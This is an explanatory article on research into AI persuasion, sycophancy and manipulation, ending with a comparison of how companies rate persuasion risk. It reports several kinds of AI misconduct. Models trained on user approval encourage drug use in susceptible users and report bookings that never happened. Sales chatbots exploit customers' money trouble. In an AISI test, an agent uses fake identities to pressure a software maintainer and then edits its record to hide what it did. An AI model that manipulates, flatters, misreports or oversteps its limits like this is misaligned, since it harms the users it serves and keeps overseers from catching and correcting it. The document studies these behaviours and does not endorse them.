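On average, the unrestricted models had no consistent advantage when arguing for the truth. Truth mattered more for large changes: debunking by GPT-4o without its safeguards moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7% that far. Debunking also had far more influence than promotion on what people said they would post on social media.

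Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds, partly because it didn't argue for the theory at all in about 15% of conversations. When it did, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, mostly by using true facts in misleading ways, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, a model might accurately describe a real government cover-up and let the listener infer that the alleged one is real too.

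False claims seem to have mattered more here than in the Levers study. People can make plenty of true points for either side of a tax policy, but 91% of these conspiracy theories were false according to the fact-check, so a model promoting them had less true material to use. Still, the models that made more false claims were not always more persuasive. Gemini made them more than twice as often as Claude but raised belief by less.

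### Arguing back less

The listener's behavior may also contribute to the AI's advantage. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

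Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change a chatbot's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less open to persuasion, and many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. In this account, he doesn't say how large the effect was, and it may be smaller for topics that matter more than exercise times.

This could explain part of what happened when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down. The slower AI seemed more human, so people may have argued with it more. Its slower pace also gave them more time to think of objections. If so, the drop in persuasion didn't come entirely from the loss of information.

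An AI isn't always more persuasive when people believe they are talking to an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. People may stop arguing with a machine because they think it has no stake in the matter, then resist if they suspect it does.

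### What remains after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the four experiments to take another survey. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders (0.5 to 2.4).

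The researchers hadn't preregistered this survey, but it covers a much longer period than earlier work. In the Levers study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained after more than a month.

If changes in opinion faded at a constant rate, 40% remaining after one month would mean 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, remaining after ten. In the expert study, about 14% remained. These are different experiments, but together they suggest that most of the change disappears quickly and a small part lasts. The lasting part is also some evidence that people weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because few would keep that up for months.

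Neither Claude's effect on donations nor the canvassers' was detectable about four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. This may not matter to a fundraiser, since the charity keeps the first donation. But a campaign that needs people to hold an opinion until election day would have to talk to them shortly before it, or repeatedly. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations build up a lasting effect.

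These results all come from typed conversations in paid surveys. In an early version of the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that people would keep up such demanding discussions without being paid. A human's voice and presence might also reduce the AI's lead, although the expert study cites recent research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

### Whether persuasion by volume is reasoning

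An AI that changes people's minds with relevant facts and sound reasons is using what El-Sayed and colleagues count as rational persuasion, which seems like a good thing. Someone who learns six new facts about rent control should be willing to reconsider it. The expert study might therefore show only that the AI was better informed than its opponents. Its lead was indeed larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 for better-informed people.

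Listeners couldn't tell good information from bad. In the expert study, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had lied (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly with their being persuaded. In Costello and colleagues' first two experiments, participants even rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative than the one that debunked them.

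The listeners can still be reasoning well. Nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and people reasonably accept most of what a fluent, confident source tells them about unfamiliar subjects. But if the AI gives them false evidence, they can end up with a false belief, and this can count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition however well they reason.

The number of claims might be a problem even if every claim is true. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add some weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. People are responding to the content in the first two cases, but in the third they would be using a mental shortcut, and an AI that piled up claims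 to exploit it would be manipulating them even with true statements. The experiments can't tell these explanations apart.

A one-sided list of true facts can also mislead, as the paltering GPT-4o showed. Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the ideal of people yielding to the better argument only works if they can consider reliable information about many positions. The human and AI persuaders in these experiments argued for only one. That is normal in a debate or an election, where someone else argues the other side, but nobody does so in a private conversation with a chatbot.

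One way to separate the cases is to check whether the new belief survives once the person learns which claims were false. Costello and colleagues did this at the end of their experiments. In the first, a second conversation corrected the false claims the AI had made when promoting the conspiracy. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. In the experiment with newer models, corrections again undid the effect of promotion, but people whom the AI had talked out of a conspiracy theory stayed persuaded. In these experiments an AI gave the corrections immediately and rebutted the specific false claims, but someone misled by a chatbot at home would usually get neither a prompt correction nor a targeted one.

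## From persuasion on request to manipulation nobody asked for

In most experiments so far, researchers told the model to persuade. A swindler or a campaign manager can give the same instruction, so the risk of misuse depends on the model's capability. The worry about a misaligned AI is that it would manipulate its developers or users without being asked, so this risk also depends on the model's propensity to try. A model that could talk anyone into anything would pose little danger of this kind if it never tried to unless asked.

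A model could acquire that propensity in at least three ways. It might imitate the manipulative people in its training text. Training might reward it for winning approval, which flattery and deceit sometimes win more easily than good advice. Or it might manipulate a person who is in the way of some unrelated task. The evidence for imitation is the weakest of the three.

### Imitation in everyday advice

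Human writing is full of guilt trips and sales pressure. A model that has learned to predict them could produce them whenever a conversation resembles those where people use them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasion in models' ordinary conversations. They took 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects, turned each into a question, and simulated 6,000 conversations between a user and one of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They told the model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in the others. Another AI then identified which of 40 persuasive techniques the replies used.

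Of the 7,657 replies in the main analysis, 7,654 contained at least one technique, but these techniques are not necessarily manipulative. The most common was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of replies. El-Sayed and colleagues call giving someone reasons rational persuasion. Framing, which appeared in 34.3% of replies, is closer to manipulation, because the same facts can lead to different decisions depending on which of them a speaker emphasises.

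The researchers also labelled 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the same posts. Only 63.4% of those contained a technique, and 22.6% contained a logical appeal. Length probably explains part of the gap between people and the models, since a long structured answer has more room for techniques than a quick comment. People relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony, and some used time pressure or threats, which the models used rarely or never.

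If models simply copied how people talk to each other, they should have used these cruder methods about as often as people did. None of the five closely matched the human mix. They also differed from one another. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, offered more affirmation and emotional support than the rest. Poungpeth and colleagues take these differences as a sign that developers' training choices shape these habits. Post-training may therefore have kept the models from reproducing much of the manipulation in their training text. But Reddit comments are a small part of that text, and a conversation that resembled a con or a bitter divorce might bring out worse behavior. The audit also used simulated users, and it counted techniques without measuring whether they changed anyone's mind.

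In the ordinary conversations, about 21% of replies encouraged the user to reflect on the question. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share fell to 3.7%. This drop matters for the experiments in earlier sections, because a model's behavior when told to persuade is a poor guide to its behavior when someone just wants advice.

Encouragement also varied with the subject of the conversation, appearing in 53.1% of replies about mental health compared with 19.6% overall. Encouragement may often be kind, but people also like to hear it, and developers train models partly on what people like.

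### How a rating can reward pleasing over helping

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop that follows pretraining and practice on model answers:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes some replies.
2. A set of reward signals rates each reply. They cover questions such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
3. Training adjusts the model so that highly rated replies become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

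The loop then starts again with the adjusted model. A good rating doesn't record whether the reply helped the user or only flattered them. Users often can't tell, because they rate replies within seconds, and bad advice may take weeks to cause problems.

A small preference for flattery can grow quickly. Suppose users approve of 80% of flattering replies and 60% of frank ones (these figures are invented), and that training teaches the model to imitate only the replies that won approval. Each round then changes the odds of a flattering reply as follows:

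new odds = old odds × (80% ÷ 60%)

If one reply in ten is flattering at the start, the odds of flattery are 1/9. Each round multiplies them by 4/3, so after ten rounds they are 1/9 × (4/3)¹⁰, or about 1.97, and roughly two replies in three are flattering. Nobody chose that outcome, and users still approved of most frank replies. In practice, developers combine user approval with other reward signals, which can limit flattery.

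### Simulated users who approve of bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran such a loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* to see how bad the results could get. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

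The researchers designed users whose approval the model could win in harmful ways. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket with software that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about errors.

Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use and reporting successful bookings that didn't exist. Its safety training had made both behaviours rare, but the loop still produced them. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems.

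Not every user of a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to relapse, so the researchers reran that setting with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave them the harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It could do this even when the background information didn't describe them as gullible.

Some invented approval rates show why so small a group is enough. Say that susceptible users approve of 90% of harmful replies and 50% of sensible ones, while everyone else approves of 10% and 70%. Overall approval is then:

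sensible advice for everyone: 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 70% = 69.6%

harmful encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.6%

encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 70% = 70.4%

Harming every user would drastically lower the model's ratings, but harming only the susceptible users raises the average rating slightly, so a developer watching the average would see an improvement.

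Standard tests of flattery and toxic language didn't catch the problem, because the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on them as it had before training. Mixing in safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harm. Williams and colleagues also had another AI remove harmful conversations before each update. This helped in some settings but backfired with the booking assistant. It stopped lying about bookings and began talking customers out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

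The experiment shows that the loop will exploit a weakness in users if one exists. The researchers built the weaknesses in, so it doesn't show how many real users have them. They concede that one of their settings was unrealistic, but argue that the result matters as long as some small fraction of real people rate replies this way, which seems hard to deny. They also point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human approval led models to mislead real annotators about whether answers were correct.

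### OpenAI withdraws an update

Within six months, OpenAI accidentally ran a much larger test of the same mechanism. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

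The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI repeated the mistake in its tests before release. It gave the new version to a small number of users, and they liked it, but asking users whether they like a model can hardly reveal that it has become too good at pleasing them. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Because no test measured sycophancy specifically, OpenAI had only these vague reports to weigh against good results, and it released the model. It later called this "the wrong call".

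OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal than a controlled experiment would be. But it does show that the problem also occurs outside simulations. The behavior was milder than what Williams and colleagues produced, since OpenAI reported general flattery and did not report that the model singled out vulnerable users.

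### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Unlike the persuasion in earlier sections, flattery pushes people further towards what they already think. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster had behaved badly, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

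They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a less agreeable AI. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic AI were 1.03 points more convinced than the others that they were in the right (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75).

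These figures are differences between two kinds of AI, so they combine the effect of flattery with any effect the less agreeable AI had in changing people's minds. The gaps were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, where the less agreeable AI agreed with the community that the person was in the wrong.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may matter a good deal. In its regressions, chats with an ordinary model moved people who leaned either way back towards the middle, while chats with a more sycophantic version had no detectable effect of this kind. If this result holds up, part of the harm of flattery is that people miss a correction they would otherwise have received.

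In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its replies more highly, and were more eager to use it again. This gives developers a commercial reason not to fix the problem. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The flattery worked equally well on both groups, so labeling advice as AI-written is unlikely to protect anyone.

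Flattery alone gives a misaligned AI little control, because it can't move people towards views they don't hold. The trust it builds would be more useful, since someone who relies on an agreeable adviser may also listen to advice that serves the adviser's goals. None of these experiments tested whether trust built through flattery has this effect.

### A sales target and a customer short of money

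Businesses often give a chatbot a goal of their own, and if they don't specify a method, the chatbot chooses one. In an example from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline's hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, the model used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

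The researchers tested 15 models on 540 such decisions. For each decision, they recorded which option the model preferred without a company goal, then made the other option the company's goal. Among the nine open models, 13.9% of replies pushed the other option when the company had set no goal, and 54.1% did when it had. The share rose to 69.3% when the instructions promised the model points for success and told it to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

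Pushing a product is ordinary salesmanship, so the more interesting question is whether the models took advantage of vulnerable customers in particular. Each message therefore had a twin in which the customer stated the opposite, for example that money was no problem. The measure of targeting is:

targeting = rise in exploitation for the vulnerable customer − rise in exploitation for the twin

Suppose a sales goal raises the share of replies that use the customer's situation as leverage from 2% to 15% for a poor customer, and from 1% to 4% for a financially comfortable one. Targeting is the difference between the two increases, here 13 − 3 = 10 points. In the open models, targeting was 10.4 points for money trouble (95% interval 8.3 to 12.4) and 6.7 for emotional distress (5.2 to 8.2). Loneliness made no difference. Customers who admitted to knowing little were exploited slightly less than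 those who claimed to know a lot, perhaps because people who claim expertise are easy to flatter.

Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the company's option, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. The basic instruction told them only to get the customer to choose an option, so they exploited these problems without being told to. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction, so the behaviour is evidently avoidable.

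No real customers took part, so these results measure only propensity. But Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised real people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and people still rated the adviser as helpful.

### How often models manipulate, and whether it works

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in experiments with Gemini 3 Pro. The nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investment and food supplements.

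An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. When the model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of these tactics. When it was instead explicitly asked not to deceive, 8.8% did, though it still had a covert goal.

The model used these tactics more than three times as often when told to, but in the policy studies the instructions didn't significantly increase its effect on people's opinions or actions. Results in the other subjects were mixed, though the instructions did make the model better at strengthening people's existing investment preferences and at reversing their choice of supplement. The researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations, so it isn't clear that the tactics were responsible.

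People whose AI appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to move toward its position, while those whose AI disparaged other groups or cast doubt on their surroundings were more likely to. These associations are only suggestive, because Akbulut and colleagues didn't assign individual tactics at random or correct for the number of comparisons. For example, a model may well appeal to guilt because it is already failing to persuade someone.

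*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found, by contrast, that emotional framing and appeals to authority had the strongest effects on behaviour, that some effects lasted a week, and that people recovered less well after repeated exposure. The two sets of results may be compatible, since appeals to emotion cover far more than guilt and fear, but they make it unwise to assume that crude manipulation fails.

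Models do not seem to have a stable level of manipulativeness that a laboratory could measure once before release. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to office-style tasks, and ranked them by how often they manipulated in each setting. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, which is almost no relationship. Where a model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do later, its instructions and incentives made the most difference, while the difficulty of the task made the most difference where it could gain by misstating a fact.

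The individual correlations are imprecise because they cover only six models, but their average is so close to zero that it gives little support to the idea that a model's tendency to manipulate carries over from one job to another. *CogManip* (2026), which used an AI judge to score 13 models, found that four of the five strongest general performers for which it had rankings were also the most manipulative, with GPT-5.4 the exception. The paper suggests that greater ability may bring greater risk, but a pattern among so few models could easily come from their developers' training choices.

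### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried, without being asked, to pressure a real person into doing something harmful. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how this happened during a routine test of hacking skills. AISI ran the test, a security challenge on a simulated network, 122 times with seven models. It let the agents use the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

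One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, decided to attack the challenge through a public software project that real people use. Adding malicious code to the project required a human maintainer's approval, so the agent researched the maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent messages and files directly to people to get them to run its code.

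AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions of various kinds in 10 of the 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 across nine of its 43 runs, which is a high rate. But most of the 19 were part of one agent's sustained effort, so the evidence that agents will manipulate people comes from very few runs.

The test conditions made misconduct more likely. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, and AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These conditions don't fully explain what happened, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI says it never instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and that the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task.

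AISI can't tell how far the agent understood that these were real people. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it made a dangerous mistake but didn't show a willingness to deceive real humans. The account also comes from AISI, which ran the test. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, though it has published a technical report and plans an independent review by METR.

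The attempt failed to persuade the maintainer. Unlike participants in the studies where AI out-argued champion debaters, who had no particular reason to resist, the maintainer had a project to protect and a habit of checking code. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment and came to no harm. Even so, AISI judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

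### Whether it matters that the model has no aim

A sceptic can explain all these cases without supposing that any model wants to manipulate people. OpenAI gave too much weight to a bad signal. The sales assistants followed a company's instructions. AISI's agent had a hard task, an open internet connection and no rule against deceiving strangers. Engineers caused these problems and can fix them, as OpenAI did within days and the developers of GPT-6.1-sol seem to have done for hidden sales goals.

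Williams and colleagues let their therapy chatbot write private notes before each reply. In these notes, the chatbot nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and only rarely stated a harmful motive. But as the researchers point out, the notes may not reflect what produced the replies, so they don't show whether the model meant to manipulate anyone.

People usually reply to the sceptic that a model can do harm without aiming to, and they are right about the victims. A customer who takes $150 when they could have had $420 has lost $270 whatever went on inside the model, and the person who never apologised to a friend has lost something too.

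The aim does matter for predicting what comes next. A model that flatters because flattery earned approval in training will probably keep flattering even when it gains nothing by it. A system pursuing a goal can change its approach when its first attempt fails. AISI's agent did this when it hid what it had done, though AISI had set the goal.

In every case here, the goal came from a user's rating, a company or a test, but the models came up with the manipulation themselves. These cases remove one reason to doubt that a misaligned AI with its own aims would manipulate people, since models already use manipulation for goals as trivial as selling a travel voucher. They are not evidence that such an AI exists.

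The sceptic also seems too confident in repairs. OpenAI could reverse its update quickly because millions of people could see the flattery. A model that manipulated only one user in fifty would be much harder to notice. When Williams and colleagues tried to correct the booking assistant, it learned a subtler way to keep its ratings up.

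## Whether persuasion came before other dangerous capabilities

A model that can nudge a few people's views on school uniforms has some persuasive skill, and a model that can guess the password "password" has some hacking skill. Neither is worth worrying about. To say which skill came first, we have to decide how much of each one counts, and the comparison is fair only if the same yardstick Y applies to both:

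persuasion came first if (date persuasion reached Y) < (date the other skill reached Y)

People who argue about the order use at least three yardsticks, often without saying which:

- matching ordinary people
- surpassing experts
- enabling severe harm, such as thousands of deaths

These standards can easily give different answers about which capability came first. Some of the best-known evidence uses one standard for persuasion and another for hacking, which is easy to do without noticing.

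### OpenAI's ratings in 2024

In 2024 OpenAI rated its new models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. In OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, the rules behind these ratings, "low" meant that a risk was not yet a significant problem, and "critical" was the maximal level of concern. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a safety report published on 8 August of that year, gave these ratings:

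| Category | Rating | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Borderline medium | Articles and chatbots by GPT-4o beat professional human-written articles in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall |
| Cybersecurity | Low | With ten attempts at each hacking challenge, GPT-4o solved 19% at high-school level, 0% at university level and 1% at professional level |
| Biological threats | Low | GPT-4o scored 69% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting |
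| Model autonomy | Low | GPT-4o never completed a full self-replication task in 100 trials |

"Medium" meant different things in different categories, so GPT-4o's higher rating for persuasion is weaker support for the claim than it appears. When OpenAI later rated its o1 model medium for persuasion, it explained that o1's arguments were about as persuasive as human writing. For hacking, OpenAI asked whether the model made it significantly easier to exploit flaws in real systems. A typical adult can't exploit such flaws at all, and would probably solve none of the high-school hacking challenges, of which GPT-4o solved a fifth. If OpenAI had graded hacking against ordinary people too, GPT-4o might have earned a medium there as well.

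The persuasion rating was also a close call, and it applied only to text. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice low after a survey of more than 3,800 Americans, in which people listened to a recorded clip or had a spoken conversation, with either the model or a person. The model's effect on their political preferences, as a share of the human effect, was:

conversations: 5.74% ÷ 8.85% ≈ 65%

recorded clips: 6.08% ÷ 7.82% ≈ 78%

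A week later, the effect of the AI conversations had dropped to 0.8%, and the effect of the clips was slightly negative. So during the same period when GPT-4 was at least matching ordinary people in typed debates, a closely related model was less persuasive than people in speech.

### How o1 changed the picture

OpenAI's first safety report on the o1 series (OpenAI, 2024) is dated 12 September 2024, five weeks after its report on GPT-4o. The company had trained the o1 models to reason through a problem before answering. It rated o1-preview, the early version, medium for both persuasion and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Going by publication dates, persuasion had been rated higher than CBRN for five weeks. The gap between the models themselves was a little longer, since outside testers had worked on GPT-4o from March to June and started on o1 in August.

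The rating for autonomy caught up next. In OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from early 2025, only cybersecurity was still low.

The test results are more informative than the ratings, because they show that hacking improved much faster than persuasion. With twelve attempts at each hacking challenge, o1-preview solved 50% at high-school level, 25% at university level and 16% at professional level. GPT-4o had solved 1% at professional level. The two models' scores aren't strictly comparable, because the set of challenges had changed and GPT-4o had only ten attempts at each, but the increase is still large.

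In the test that compared replies on a Reddit debate forum, GPT-4o and the o1 models all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI's December 2024 report on the finished o1 describes another test where people compared short political messages and chose the more persuasive one. The latest GPT-4o beat every version of o1 tested. The closest was o1 without its safety training, which won 47.1% of comparisons. The released o1 wasn't included because it refused to write political persuasion.

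OpenAI says this version of GPT-4o received more training on user preferences than earlier versions. That fits the evidence that training on what people like can make a model more persuasive even if nobody intends it. Training a model to reason seems to have helped much more with hacking. If so, a developer can bring one skill forward by putting more effort into the training that improves it, and the order in which the skills arrive isn't inherent to language models.

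The one exception was a game where a model had to trick another AI into saying a secret word. The o1 series did about 20% better at it than GPT-4o. But the other AI was a copy of GPT-4o playing a human, and it may be easy to fool in ways that people aren't.

### OpenAI stops rating persuasion

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its rules, the company tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

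- Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can follow how close models are to causing it.
- Severe: the harm would be thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once the process has begun.

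OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but didn't say which criteria they fail. Measurability is very unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI's report on o1 had described four persuasion tests. The last three criteria are more likely. Propaganda already existed in 2021, and unlike the release of a virus, a change of opinion can fade or be countered by argument.

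I don't find this fully convincing, even on OpenAI's own terms. 

The net-new criterion also covers outcomes that were possible in 2021 but not at the same scale or cost. A campaign that holds a separate, well-informed conversation with each of ten million voters could qualify on cost alone. A stolen election, or a war caused by a false belief, can be very hard to undo.

OpenAI also gave as reasons that its rules already forbid using its products to manipulate political views and that it investigates influence operations that try. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory matter. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi wrote that he had thought the inclusion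 of persuasion was one of the best things about the original framework. He objected that OpenAI hadn't even kept it as a "research category", the label for risks that the company studies but doesn't yet track.

The removal may have had practical consequences. Under the old rules, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated high after safeguards. It said o1 stayed below that level partly because it did not outperform top human writers. About a year later, leading models, including OpenAI's, were more persuasive than champion debaters. Debating in typed conversation is a different test from writing an article, but this result might well have led to a high rating and forced OpenAI to add safeguards before release. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new rules, reports on biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but gives no persuasion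 rating.

The new framework still covers persuasion as a means to other harms. One research category, long-range autonomy, covers models that could carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, tricking people where necessary. Another covers models that use deception to undermine their safeguards.

### Google DeepMind and the EU add manipulation

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025. Its safety framework dates from May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis. A model crosses the threshold if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting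 shutdown*, 2025). The study by Akbulut and colleagues, which Google DeepMind (2026) presented in March, is one such test.

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), Google DeepMind labels its manipulation threshold "exploratory" and says that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. It also introduced lower warning levels for risks that are significant but not severe, with one each for CBRN and misalignment but none for manipulation.

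DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft for models that cross its manipulation threshold as for those that cross its CBRN or cyber threshold. It argues against stricter protection because it expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly and believes society can defend itself. OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable also reflects a concern with speed. The two companies may therefore agree on how persuasion causes harm and disagree mainly on whether slow harm belongs in this kind of document.

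The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI therefore still has a formal process for manipulation, although its best-known framework leaves it out.

On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of that framework was on the way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's announcement of its rating for a model called Astra still linked to the April 2025 version.

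These lists reflect what companies and regulators consider severe, urgent and measurable. They are poor evidence of which skill appeared first, because a company can add or remove a category without any change in its models.

### The dates side by side

| Area | Milestone | When the evidence dates from | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 messages roughly match those of lay writers | November to December 2022 | 2023; final paper 2025 |
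| Persuasion | GPT-4 with personal data beats lay debaters | December 2023 to April 2024 | 2024; final paper 2025 |
| Persuasion | OpenAI rates GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low elsewhere | By August 2024 | August 2024 |
| Biology | OpenAI rates o1-preview medium for CBRN, level with persuasion | By September 2024 | September 2024 |
| Biology | OpenAI first treats a model as "High" | By July 2025 | July 2025 |
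| Persuasion | Leading models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers | October 2025 to May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Cyber | OpenAI first treats a model as "High" | By February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Cyber | OpenAI first rates a model "Critical" | By September 2026 | September 2026 |

Publication dates alone would be misleading. The final paper on GPT-3's messages came out in the same year as the first "High" rating for biology, but its data were more than two and a half years older. Companies usually publish their ratings when they release a model, while academic papers can take years to appear.

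A model may have a skill for some time before anyone tests it, so even the date when researchers collected their data shows only that the skill had appeared by then. In a 2026 study, for example, Llama 3.1 405B performed about as well as the average experienced debater, but Meta had released the model in July 2024.

For biology, a "High" rating means that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. For cyber, it means that a model could remove the obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically. OpenAI applied both ratings as a precaution, so the dates show when it could no longer rule out the capability, which may be earlier than when a model had it.

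Persuasion came early if models are compared with ordinary people. Models had roughly matched lay writers in short typed messages by the end of 2022, long before OpenAI considered any model dangerous in biology or hacking. But ordinary people are a reasonable benchmark for persuasion, which everyone practises from childhood, and a very poor one for hacking or virology. A chatbot of 2022 could probably also answer more questions about viruses than the average adult. Persuasion stands out by this measure largely because matching an ordinary person sounds impressive for persuasion and trivial for the other skills.

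Experts are a better benchmark, since every field has them. In 2024, GPT-4o's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professionals. By May 2026, leading models were clearly more persuasive than champion debaters in typed conversation. If the two tests are comparable, models must have overtaken experts between those dates.

AI hacking ability rose from almost nothing to a very high level in roughly the same period. GPT-4o solved 1% of professional hacking challenges. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The "High" rating for cyber came in the middle of the debater and canvasser experiments. Persuasion may have passed the expert level a few months before or after hacking did, but the evidence is too coarse to tell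 which.

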